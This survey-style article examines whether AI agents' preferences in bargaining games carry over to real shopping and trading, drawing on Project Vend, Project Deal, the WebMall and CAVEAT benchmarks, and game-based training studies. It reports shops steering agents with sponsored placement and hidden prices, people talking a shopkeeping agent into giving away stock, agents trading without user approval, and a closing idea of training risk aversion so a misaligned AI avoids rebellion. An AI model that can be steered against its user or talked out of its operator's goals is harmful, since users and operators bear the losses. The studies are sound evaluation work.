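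A two-player bargaining game can't show whether an agent prefers the first seller to reply, because there is only one seller. Suppose three shops offer the same blender for $60, $52 and $48, in that order, to an agent that can spend $65. An agent that buys at the first acceptable price pays $60, and one that waits for all three offers pays $48. If only the $60 shop existed and would not negotiate, both agents would pay $60. In the ultimatum game, a responder who wants money should take any positive offer, but an agent that takes the first acceptable offer from these three shops pays $12 more than it needs to.

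*GLEE*'s results don't contradict the Microsoft study's, because they concern the size of an opening offer rather than which of several players makes an offer first. When models made the opening offer to people, its size had a correlation of 0.63 with the first player's final payoff. When people made the opening offer to models, the correlation was only 0.18. Models therefore seem less influenced than people by the size of an opening offer, but they could still be strongly influenced by who makes an offer first.

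### Real shops and real belongings

All these trades were simulated, but in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. After one of them questioned the 25% employee discount because nearly all the customers were employees, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

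A second report, Anthropic's December 2025 update on *Project Vend*, describes a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80%. However, that agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Because so many things changed at once, it's unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

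The shopkeeper remained easy to exploit. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test it, and they persuaded it to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training Claude to be helpful. An ultimatum game in which the model makes one offer doesn't test whether it can keep refusing a persistent customer.

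In Project Deal, Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users for approval. The employees generally considered the deals fair, but one ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned because his agent had not learned enough about him from an interview of less than ten minutes.

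Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew their users' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to trade, talked to Claude for five minutes about their tastes and ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still got about four in ten pairs wrong. They traded well with what they knew, and missing information about the users did more harm than poor trading. In an ultimatum game, by contrast, an agent needs to know little about its user except that they prefer more money.

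### Which bargaining habits persist?

The most consistent result is that stronger models do better. Project Deal ran four versions of the same market, two of them with a random mix of Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The choice of model also affected negotiations more than the instructions did in Project Swap.

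The size of this advantage varies with the market. In the consumer negotiations, changing the seller that faced GPT-3.5 moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, but changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6. In Project Deal, the two roles mattered about equally. In *GLEE*, where many of the models were closer in ability, no model was best against every opponent. A large lead in ability probably carries over from one negotiation to another, but a small one may not.

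Users may not notice the difference between deals made by Opus and Haiku. Project Deal's participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Users who told their agents to bargain aggressively had asked for higher prices, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction made no clear difference to their agents' prices.

It is less clear whether concessions in bargaining games carry over to markets. Models that sell below cost or give discounts are making concessions, but a single offer in an ultimatum game is a poor measure of how they respond to pressure. Games with repeated offers, such as those in *GLEE*, are closer to what a seller faces.

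There is even less evidence that fair splits persist. Agents in a market can't divide the gains equally when neither side knows how large they are, so they may split the difference between two offers. In Project Deal's bicycle sale, Opus asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. That midpoint isn't necessarily fair, because a higher opening price would have moved it in the seller's favour. One sale can't establish a general habit, and none of these studies compared a model's ultimatum offers with its share of the gains in a market.

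The ultimatum game doesn't involve keeping to a budget, choosing whom to contact or waiting for rival offers, so its results can't predict how agents will do these things. An evaluator could test whether an agent waits for rival offers by having several sellers offer the same blender at different prices and randomising who replies first. The difference between the price the agent pays and the lowest price on offer would show how much more it pays by not waiting.

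## Why are results less consistent when a task needs broader skills?

An agent that buys from the first seller to reply may care about price and still overpay, because it never compared the offers. The same problem affects any measurement of preferences in a shopping task, because the agent has to find the products, read their details and remember them before it can choose. An error at any of these steps can change what it buys.

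### How errors can look like preferences

Suppose an agent sees a clean list of four similar blenders and picks the cheapest 90% of the time. In a shop, it has to complete five steps before it can make the same comparison: search with the right term, open the four pages, read each price, add the delivery charge and remember the totals. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and if any of them fails, the agent picks one of the four blenders at random. All five steps succeed in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of runs, so the agent buys the cheapest blender in

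0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.25 ≈ 0.75

of all runs. An evaluator would see the rate fall from 90% to 75% and might conclude that the agent cares less about price in a shop. Its preference hasn't changed.

In a failed run, an agent that loses track might buy whatever the shop lists first rather than choose at random. If the shop lists the cheapest blender first, this agent buys it in 92% of runs. If the shop lists an expensive sponsored product first, the agent buys the cheapest blender in 70% of runs. Compared with its choices from the clean list, the agent would look more price-sensitive in the first shop and much less price-sensitive in the second, even though its preference and error rate are the same in both.

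Errors can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent picks the cheapest blender only 80% of the time from a clean list, but completes each step 99% of the time. It buys the cheapest blender in 77% of its shop runs, slightly more often than the first agent. A company comparing their purchases would choose the second agent, despite its weaker preference for low prices. That might be the right choice, since the company is paying for the purchases.

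An evaluator can work backwards from 75% to 90% only if they know how often the steps fail and what the agent does when they fail. The competence checks that Fish and colleagues use in stylised tasks serve a similar purpose. The calculation is less exact in an online shop, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, and one confusing page can cause several steps to fail together.

### Skills that work separately but not together

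A model may have every skill that a task requires and still not use one of them when it has to combine them. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions that a model could either answer or refuse. Refusing scored 0, and the researchers varied the points for right and wrong answers. A model that has a probability *p* of being right should answer when

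*p* × (points for a right answer) > (1 − *p*) × (points lost for a wrong one).

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only when it is more than 89% sure. If a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold is 11%, so even a blind guess among four options is worth making.

This task requires a model to answer a question, judge how likely its answer is to be right, and weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Wu and colleagues isolated the last skill by replacing the question with a pure gamble, in which the model could pick one of four boxes or decline. They wrote 100 versions of the prompt, some with doors instead of boxes.

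The clearest comparison comes from an extreme case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering. The models refused to answer graduate-level science questions only 6% to 42% of the time, but they refused the gamble, with the same points at stake, 93% to 99% of the time. The gamble shows that the models avoid a bad bet when the bet is the whole task, so their low refusal rate on the science questions is not enough to show that they favor risk. Overconfidence may explain part of the gap, because a model that is certain of its answer expects no loss from giving it, while a box picked blindly in the gamble loses three times out of four.

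The researchers then tried to help the models by separating the steps. One version listed all three steps in a single prompt. Another used a separate prompt for each step and passed each result to the next. The table shows the average scores of six models from 2024 on the science questions. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and a model that refused every question would score 0.

| Prompt | Right earns 1, wrong loses 8 | Right earns 8, wrong loses 1 |
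|---|---|---|
| Question only, no mention of points | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Points stated, refusal allowed | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| The three steps listed in one prompt | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| A separate prompt for each step | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Listing the steps barely helped, but separating them removed more than half of the loss when mistakes were heavily penalized. GPT-4o improved from −3.21 to −0.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the models using expected value, which the models could already calculate but often neglected. In one sample answer, a model gave its confidence as 95% but concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

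Using separate prompts only partly solved the problem. The average model would still have done better on the risky science questions by refusing them all, and when guessing was worthwhile, the separate prompts slightly lowered the scores. But the result is a reason to expect less consistent behaviour in a shop. An agent that isn't sure whether a blender can handle hot soup has to look for the answer, judge how far to trust what it found, and weigh the trouble of a return. If it buys the blender anyway, an evaluator can't tell from the purchase alone whether the agent is willing to take risks or never weighed the risk. The job-search task also required a calculation with several parts, which may be why so many answers there fitted no discount factor.

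### How often agents find the right products

An agent must find the right products before it can weigh price against quality. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tests this with four simulated electronics shops, which contain 4,421 offers taken from real shops, and 91 tasks that require an agent to search all four. The shops use different layouts and categories, and describe the same product in different words. The tasks have correct answers, so an agent's preferences should make little difference. The table gives completion rates from the benchmark's 2026 version, using the best set-up for each model and type of task.

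| Task | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Find every offer for a named product, or for products with stated features | 69% | 69% |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 63% | 54% |
| Find products from a vague request, or find substitutes or compatible parts | 64% | 44% |
| Add given products to the basket, or check out | 100% | 86% |
| Find the cheapest offer and buy it | 75% | 75% |

GPT-5.4 never failed to use a basket or a checkout page, so its difficulty was in finding and comparing offers. A task counts as complete only if the agent returns every correct offer and nothing else, and many of GPT-5.4's failures were near misses. On the vague requests, it found 83% of the correct offers on average, and 88% of the offers it returned were correct.

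Missing a single offer can still distort a measurement of an agent's preferences, for example if it was the only offer for blender B. The best set-up fails to identify the cheapest offer in 37% of tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that a purchase reflects a comparison of the right products.

Memory also affected results, but inconsistently. Peeters and colleagues gave some agents a notepad that lasted through the whole task. It raised GPT-5.4's completion rate from 54% to 63% on searches for the cheapest offer, but lowered it from 64% to 55% on vague requests. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which visited more pages before it found the right one, improved from 52% to 69% on searches for specific products. With only 91 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance. Removing the page's text had a much larger effect. With only screenshots, Qwen completed almost nothing, often because it kept clicking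 on an element that was no longer there, so its preferences could not be usefully measured under those conditions.

Some shopping errors come from comparing the wrong numbers. Wadi and Ma's Tool-Lab gave eight models vague instructions, charged them for inspecting products, and found, among other problems, that agents missed unit prices. Suppose 200 grams of coffee cost $6 and 500 grams cost $10. An agent that reads only the price tags buys the small pack, which costs $30 a kilogram, instead of the large one, which costs $20 a kilogram. The purchase looks like a preference for spending less now, or for small packs, but the agent may have meant to buy the coffee with the lower unit price.

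### When agents stop searching too early

A shop also affects how long an agent searches. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine simulated marketplaces, including general retail, groceries and holiday lodging. Each request states requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lightest weight and the longest battery life. In every task, exactly one product meets all the requirements and is best on every preference. The agent never has to trade one preference off against another, so the tasks measure competence rather than tendency.

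Every task comes in two versions with identical products, prices and requests. The shop is neutral in one version, and in the other it uses features such as sponsored placements or discount badges to steer customers towards a randomly chosen set of products that never includes the best one. Nothing on the page is false, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it buys.

Five models, one each from the GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Grok families, bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% of runs in the shops that steered them. The rate for the most resistant model, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues then switched on one kind of steering at a time in the general shop and ran GPT-5.6 Sol 60 times with each.

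| Steering in the general shop | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products near the top | 63% |
| A default ranking that favours the platform's choices | 75% |
| Full price shown only on the product page | 83% |
| Preselected extras and upgrades | 90% |
| Discount badges and reference prices | 93% |
| Extra steps to reach other products | 95% |
| Trust badges and prominent reviews | 97% |
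| Low-stock and popularity messages | 98% |
| All eight together | 52% |

The most effective methods control which products the agent sees first, or when it learns the full price. Messages meant to make a product more attractive had little effect, and differences of one to three runs out of 60 may be chance. Labels and sales messages had strong effects in other simulated shops, but the requests there were often for a good product, with no stated criteria. The requests here specify what the user wants, so a badge is less likely to change the decision.

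To test the effect of prominent placement, the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot. Before the move, the agent visited the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, the agent visited it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The 15 extra visits can't account for 48 purchases, so in many runs the agent must have bought a product it would previously have looked at and rejected. One explanation is that the agent now found an acceptable product early and stopped before it reached the better one.

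Early stopping was most obvious in a larger version with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In the neutral shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs, even though that product was never on the first page. With a steered first page, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on that page and buying a product that met the requirements but was not the best. It had steps left, since no agent in the study reached its limit of 250.

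Stopping early is sometimes sensible. Loading another page of results takes time and computing, and a user who wants a $60 blender shouldn't pay an agent $5 to save $2. An agent on *WebMall* that used GPT-5.4 cost between 34 and 56 cents per task, so a few more pages would usually add little to the price of an expensive laptop. The agent would still need to estimate how much better the remaining products could be, and a page full of products that the shop wants to sell is a poor sample for judging that.

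### How a missed product creates a false preference

If the agent misses the one product that is best in every respect, it has to choose among products with different strengths and weaknesses. Its choice then depends on how it tends to make trade-offs, even though the task has a right answer.

Suppose page 1 of the results lists blender A at $40 with a rating of 4.1 and blender B at $60 with a rating of 4.6. Blender D, on page 3, has the same price as A and the same rating as B. An agent that reads only page 1 has to choose between a lower price and a higher rating. If it buys A, the evaluator may record a preference for low prices, although the agent would have bought D if it had seen it.

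Li and colleagues found that the order of preferences in a request could determine which one the agent favoured. In the shops with 2,112 products, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol two preferences in either order, such as light weight and long battery life for a laptop. The agent always stopped within the first three pages and never found the best product. Among the products it had inspected, it bought the best one on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanations stated that the user wanted to prioritise the preference mentioned first.

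An evaluator who used only one wording would have found a strong and apparently stable preference for light laptops, or for long battery life. In the neutral version of the same shops, that preference could rarely show, because the agent usually found the laptop that was best on both weight and battery life.

### Reading and remembering

An agent can also find the best product and then reject it by mistake. Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which this happened because the agent misread, forgot or misjudged a relevant fact. Most often, it confused the advertised price with the price the user would have to pay. The 23 runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and shop version. In 13 of these, another run with the same set-up succeeded, which would be unlikely if the agent had a stable dislike of the product.

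A shop can make this confusion more likely. In one version, the search results showed the price of one product's basic configuration, and the price of the configuration the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller version of the model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one whose full price appeared late. The agent probably thought it was paying less for that product, although its purchases alone would suggest it was willing to pay more.

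An agent may calculate a value correctly but not use it in its final answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered chemistry questions using a simulator that produced reports of up to 846,800 characters. They received each report either in full or as a table of contents from which they could open sections. The agents computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often with the table of contents. A shopping agent might work out that product B is cheaper after delivery and still buy product A. Evaluators therefore need to record whether the agent saw the price, whether it calculated the total correctly, and whether it used that total in its choice.

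In the purchasing task in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent extracts four suppliers' current quotes from a list that also contains drafts, superseded quotes and quotes for other purchases, then calculates the full cost from each supplier. To choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, the agent also needs a deadline that the user hasn't stated, which it can get only by searching or asking the user. An evaluator can check the quotes, costs and deadline separately to see which step led to a wrong choice.

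### Do separate steps help shopping agents?

Li and colleagues changed their agent in a way that resembles the separate prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's requirements and preferences, without adding any priorities the user didn't state. This record then stays fixed. Before buying, the agent can call a tool that makes it argue, using evidence from the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change its choice.

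| Share buying the best product, with steering | GPT-5.6 Terra, general shop | GPT-5.6 Sol (high reasoning), 2,112 products |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 11.7% | 0% |
| Advice to search broadly and check, in the prompt | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Written record and checking tool | 66.7% | 80.0% |

Extra effort can't explain most of the improvement, because agents with the advice took nearly as many steps as agents with the tool. In the large shop, agents reached 66.7% with the checking tool alone and 6.7% with the written record alone. This is consistent with early stopping being the main problem there, but each figure comes from only 15 runs. The smaller Qwen3.5 27B reached just 4.2% with the full set-up on a set of tasks in the general shop, so a model still needs to be capable enough to carry out the steps.

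The same model can thus look careless or careful to someone measuring its preferences, depending on the software around it. This means the model's name alone doesn't identify the agent that produced a result.

### Have stronger models closed the gap?

Language models have nearly mastered shopping in a neutral shop with a clear request. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, bought the best product in all 60 runs in CAVEAT's general shop, even with low reasoning effort. Scores in *WebMall* are lower partly because it tested an earlier model and partly because its tasks are harder. The agent has to search four shops and often return a complete set of offers.

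Progress is slower when the shop steers the agent. In the general shop with all eight methods switched on, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.0%, but at the same effort it still failed every time in the large shop, which has 2,112 products instead of about 70.

Newer models still make many errors in longer tasks where the agent has to decide what information to get. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), agents pay sellers for data and searches to answer research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average quality score but passed only 43 of 76 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 38 and GPT-6 Astra passed 33. The fees didn't limit these agents much, as Claude Fable 5.2 spent less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on its own computing. Some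 agents searched for too long. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro made eight purchases of listings and searches and ran out of turns before submitting an answer, whereas GPT-6 Astra bought two searches and one page and scored 81 out of 100.

These are research questions rather than purchases, and Visa's shopping benchmark from the same month mainly tests whether agents find out what the customer wants. Neither directly estimates how often the newest models miss a better product in a shop, but together they suggest that an evaluator still has to check for such errors, even with the best models.

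### Other explanations and how to test them

A model may choose differently in a game and in a shopping task for reasons other than a lack of skill. It may repeat the usual solution to a game it knows from its training text, the user's shopping request may be unclear, or the shopping task may lead it to follow different social norms. Each explanation predicts a different result when an evaluator changes one part of the task.

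| Explanation | What the evaluator changes | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to find, read or remember something | Hand it the full product list with final prices | Its choices go back to those in the short question |
| It recognised a famous game | Change the payoffs so that the usual answer loses | It still gives the usual answer |
| The request was unclear | State the budget or the priority | Its choices change, although it had already read the prices correctly |
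| The shop evoked different norms | Describe one list as a shop and then as plain options, with no searching in either | Its choices differ between the descriptions |

Existing tools make it partly possible to give an agent the products directly. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) ran the *WebMall* tasks through four interfaces. In one, the agent browsed the shops' pages, and in the others it got product data through search or direct requests to the shops. An agent that writes its own search terms can still miss a product, so giving it a complete list is the stricter check. The list should also be short and clearly laid out, because an agent may handle the same facts differently in another format.

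Allouah and colleagues report that a product's position still affects agents' choices when they receive the products as text and don't have to browse. Trouble with navigating pages therefore can't fully explain these effects. The agent may tend to favour certain places in a list, and an evaluator should treat that tendency as part of the agent's behaviour, not as a result of how the shop is set up.

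Models may recognize famous games because so much has been written about them. A model trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game might give the usual answer without working it out, then behave less predictably in a shopping task that has no such answer. Disguising the game does not isolate the effect of recognition, because a new story can also change the norms, as Cook and colleagues' currency trade did.

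*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a cleaner method. One version of each game keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the names of the actions. Another changes the payoffs so that the result known from research on people is no longer profitable. In the ordinary ultimatum game, for example, a responder offered 33 points gains by accepting, because refusing brings nothing. In the altered game, refusing brings 40 points, so accepting the same offer leaves the responder 7 points worse off. A model that accepts in both games appears to be reciting a memorized answer, while one that switches to refusing is responding to the payoffs. The researchers present every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, so that every model faces the offers that reveal this difference. Recitation should produce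 the same familiar answer repeatedly, rather than the scattered errors expected from a lack of skill.

There is also evidence that models do more than recite. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. It gives three reasons to think the models were reasoning: they faced combinations of opponents that their training text could not have contained, different models played in clearly different styles although they had presumably been trained on the same literature, and their explanations changed as they worked out what an opponent was doing. The different styles are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers' training could have taught each model its own habits, and a model's written explanation may not match what produced its move. Changing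 the payoffs avoids both problems.

Recognition is a less likely explanation for simple product choices, because no textbook gives the right answer to a choice between a $40 blender and a $60 one. But a model may recognise the product and rely on what it remembers about the brand's reputation or an old price instead of the information on the page. Li and colleagues gave every product and seller in their marketplaces an invented name, so the failures there can't come from such memories.

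*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) illustrates the check for unclear requests. Models saw pictures of shop shelves and had to choose a product of a given kind, in response to a request that didn't mention price. They read the price correctly on 99% to 100% of shelves, but chose by product and not by price. The researchers then changed only the prompt, to describe a shopper on a tight budget. With this prompt, a 1% rise in a product's price cut its sales by about 2.3% with Qwen3.8 Flash and 2.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5, and GPT-6 Luna reacted even more strongly. The average in published studies of brand sales is about 2.6%. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have been wrong to infer either that the models couldn't read the shelf or that they would ignore price for every user.

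Unclear requests can't explain the failures in CAVEAT, because one product is best on everything the user asked for. A change of norms can't explain them either, because both versions of each marketplace present the same purchase in the same setting. Norms may matter more when researchers compare a game about sharing money with a purchase, or one kind of purchase with another. In the study by Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, for example, models' choices depended on whether a purchase seemed like a treat, even though the models were shown both products and didn't have to search for them.

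More than one explanation can apply to the same purchase. If an agent misses blender D, it has to choose between A and B. The user's request doesn't settle that choice, so it may depend on how the shop looks. If an evaluator gives the agent the full list, the agent no longer misses D, and the other problems don't arise. If the evaluator only adds the budget to the request, the agent may choose more consistently between A and B but still never find D.

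## Does training on games or gambles change behaviour elsewhere?

An agent that never finds blender D needs better search skills, while one that finds every blender but still buys one its user wouldn't want needs different priorities. Developers could try to train either the skills or the priorities with games, which are easy to generate and score. Some researchers have trained skills this way and others have trained tendencies, but only one of the studies below then tested its models on shopping.

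### Puzzle games and an online shop

In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each of three puzzle games, then tested the copies in WebShop without further training.

- In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.
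- In Minesweeper, the player uncovers the cells of a grid that hides mines. Each number shows how many of the neighbouring cells contain one, and uncovering a mine loses the game.
- In Rush Hour, the player slides cars and trucks back and forth until a red car can reach the exit.

The usual way to train a model on such games is to reward it for winning and give it nothing for losing. Every move in a lost game then gets the same blame, including the good ones. Wang and colleagues added feedback on each turn from a solver, a conventional program that can work out how to finish the game from any position. The solver calculates *N*, the smallest number of moves still needed to win, and each move earns

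score = *N*(before the move) − *N*(after the move).

Suppose a Sokoban puzzle is 12 moves from a win. The best move leaves 11 and scores 1. Walking into a wall changes nothing and scores 0, while a step in the wrong direction leaves 13 and scores −1. A push that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores −12, a penalty equal to the number of moves that remained.

A few scores like −12 could dominate the training, so the researchers pass every score through the inverse hyperbolic sine, which barely changes small numbers but shrinks large ones. The fatal push then counts about 3.6 times as much as a good move instead of 12 times. They rescale the results, multiply them by 0.1 and add them to the reward for the whole game. Because the solver evaluates positions that the model itself has reached, the model also gets feedback on how to recover from its own mistakes, which it would get little of by copying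 the solver's perfect games.

The researchers compared this method with four others. GRPO, GSPO and DAPO use only the final result of each game, while GiGPO also compares moves made from similar positions in different attempts. Besides WebShop, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based household where the agent follows instructions such as heating an object and putting it away. The table gives success rates, averaged over the three games or over the agents trained on them.

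| Training | The games themselves | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| GRPO | 44.9% | 27.2% | 17.5% |
| GSPO | 41.9% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| DAPO | 44.7% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| GiGPO | 45.4% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| CAST | 62.1% | 37.9% | 22.7% |

All five methods made the model much better at the games, but only CAST improved its average result in the shop. Getting better at a game is therefore not enough for the skill to carry over. CAST may have helped in the shop because it gives feedback on each turn, or its agents may have learned more, since they also played the games best.

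The gain in WebShop is 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 more successes in the 500 test requests, and it depended on the game. Training on Minesweeper raised the success rate to 25.1%, while training on Rush Hour raised it only to 19.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. Hidden information may not explain the difference. Minesweeper is the only one of the three games that has it, and a shopper also has to uncover information before choosing, but Minesweeper helped least in ALFWorld, where an agent has to look for hidden objects too.

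### Economic judgement or general skill?

One WebShop request was for an easy-to-clean, walnut-coloured sofa table in solid wood for less than $260. The untrained model opened the page of a brown table that had no colour options, wrongly concluded that its instructions forbade searching for "walnut", and bought the table. The model trained on Sokoban also opened an unsuitable table first, but it went back, added "walnut" to its search and found a $237 table that came in four colours. It selected walnut and bought the table.

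Wang and colleagues interpret this as recovering from a mistake and checking requirements before an irreversible step, habits that Sokoban rewards. The outcome was also partly luck, because the model apparently did not detect that its click on walnut had worked. It noted that the page looked the same and bought the table as the best available option.

None of this requires economic judgement. The games have no prices, and a WebShop purchase counted as a success if it met every requirement, including the price limit. The improvement in ALFWorld, which involves no buying, also suggests a general skill at multi-step tasks. Learning to give one action per turn in the right format can't explain much of the gain, because the other four methods taught the same format.

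Agents trained on games still have only modest skill at shopping. They all met a smaller share of requests than the best agent of 2022, which was trained in WebShop itself and met 29%.

### From economics questions to games

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on material much closer to economics. They collected 1,800 questions on 15 topics, including behavioural biases, logic and game theory. They first trained the model to imitate 868 correct solutions written by a larger model, then rewarded it for its own correct answers. On 300 new questions, its score rose from 145 to 186.

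The researchers then had the model play ten games against a copy of itself, 20 times each. They counted how often the two copies reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. The rate rose from 59% to 69%. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise over 200 plays, but two of the ten games accounted for about three quarters of it. In the game most like a market, where two sellers compete, the rate fell from 15% to 10%, a difference of one play in 20.

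Reaching equilibrium more often doesn't always lead to a better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, although both would earn more by cooperating. The trained model reached that equilibrium every time.

After training, the model's win rate against GPT-4o-mini in ten other games rose from 49% to 56%. That is seven more wins in 100 games, which could easily be luck. It won nine of ten negotiations, up from seven, but still lost every game of nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles and a formula gives the winning move. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to think about incentives rather than tricks for particular games.

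The training and test tasks here are more alike than Sokoban and shopping are. The training questions covered game theory, and some were directly about equilibria, so the model had trained on the ideas it needed, though not on these games. The study had no shopping task.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the "moral" version to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The training examples came from economic games, with answers calculated for each kind of player.

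The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull express the moral player's aim as

value = (1 − *m*) × own payoff + *m* × own payoff if the other player did the same,

where *m* is the weight on the moral question. Suppose two players earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both exploit the other, while a player who exploits a cooperator earns $4. A selfish player facing a cooperator takes the $4. With *m* = 0.5, exploiting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and cooperating is worth 3, so the moral player cooperates.

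After training, both versions behaved more consistently in the games than the original GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues then tested them on two other tasks. The first concerned self-driving cars that may have to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Both versions approved of saving more lives, but they differed on buying such a car. The rational version's stated willingness to buy one fell when family members would be riding in it, while the moral version's did not depend on who the passengers were. The original model's answers consistently put others before itself.

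In the second task, two sellers set prices repeatedly. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, every version charged more than the competitive price. GPT-4o charged the most, close to a monopolist's price, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational version charged the competitive price, the moral version charged well below it, and GPT-4o charged slightly above it. Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o's prices the most and the moral version's the least.

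Training on games therefore changed behaviour in a market, but not always as the theory predicts. A seller that chooses whatever price would earn it the most if its rival charged the same should charge the monopoly price, but the moral version charged low prices. The formula can't explain this if only the sellers' profits count, so the model may have learned a broader idea of decency, such as not overcharging customers. A developer who trains a tendency in a game can't assume that it will lead to the same behaviour in a shop.

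The models in this study only set prices. The question about buying a car is the closest the study comes to shopping, and the model answers it by stating an intention, without having to compare products.

### Setting a model's aversion to risk

A developer can also aim for a precise number. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose aversion to risk, *β*, they had measured at about 0.009. The target was 0.0001 for one copy, which makes it almost indifferent to risk, and 0.0045 for the other. For each pair of investment portfolios in the training data, they calculated the odds with which a chooser with the target *β* would pick A over B:

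ln(odds of A over B) = *κ*(*V*_A − *V*_B),

where *V* is the value of a portfolio at that *β* and *κ* sets how decisive the chooser is. They then adjusted the model until its own odds matched.

On pairs of portfolios that the copies had not seen, their estimated *β* values were 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. The earlier choice was between investment A, with an expected return of 8%, and the riskier investment B, with 12%. The estimates imply that the first copy would choose B about 98% of the time and the second would choose it close to half the time.

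Reaching the target *β* did not automatically make the model's choices stable. An early version of the training gave one copy the target *β* of 0.0001 but made it much more sensitive to a worse third portfolio. The index of this effect, where 1 means no change, fell from 0.92 before training to 0.36. Buchanan and Foster revised the training to also penalise the model for reacting to a third option or to the order of the list, and the index rose to 0.95. A developer who wants a shopping agent to ignore page layout may likewise have to train for that separately.

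The new portfolios had the same format as those in training, and the model answered with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the trained attitude would persist when the model reasons at greater length or faces a different kind of decision.

### A cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether the effects of training carried over beyond the training format. They were interested in safety, because an AI system with bad aims might, if it disliked risk enough, accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion that could gain it far more.

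Their target was constant absolute risk aversion, which gives a gain of *x* dollars the utility

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*αx*), with *α* = 0.01.

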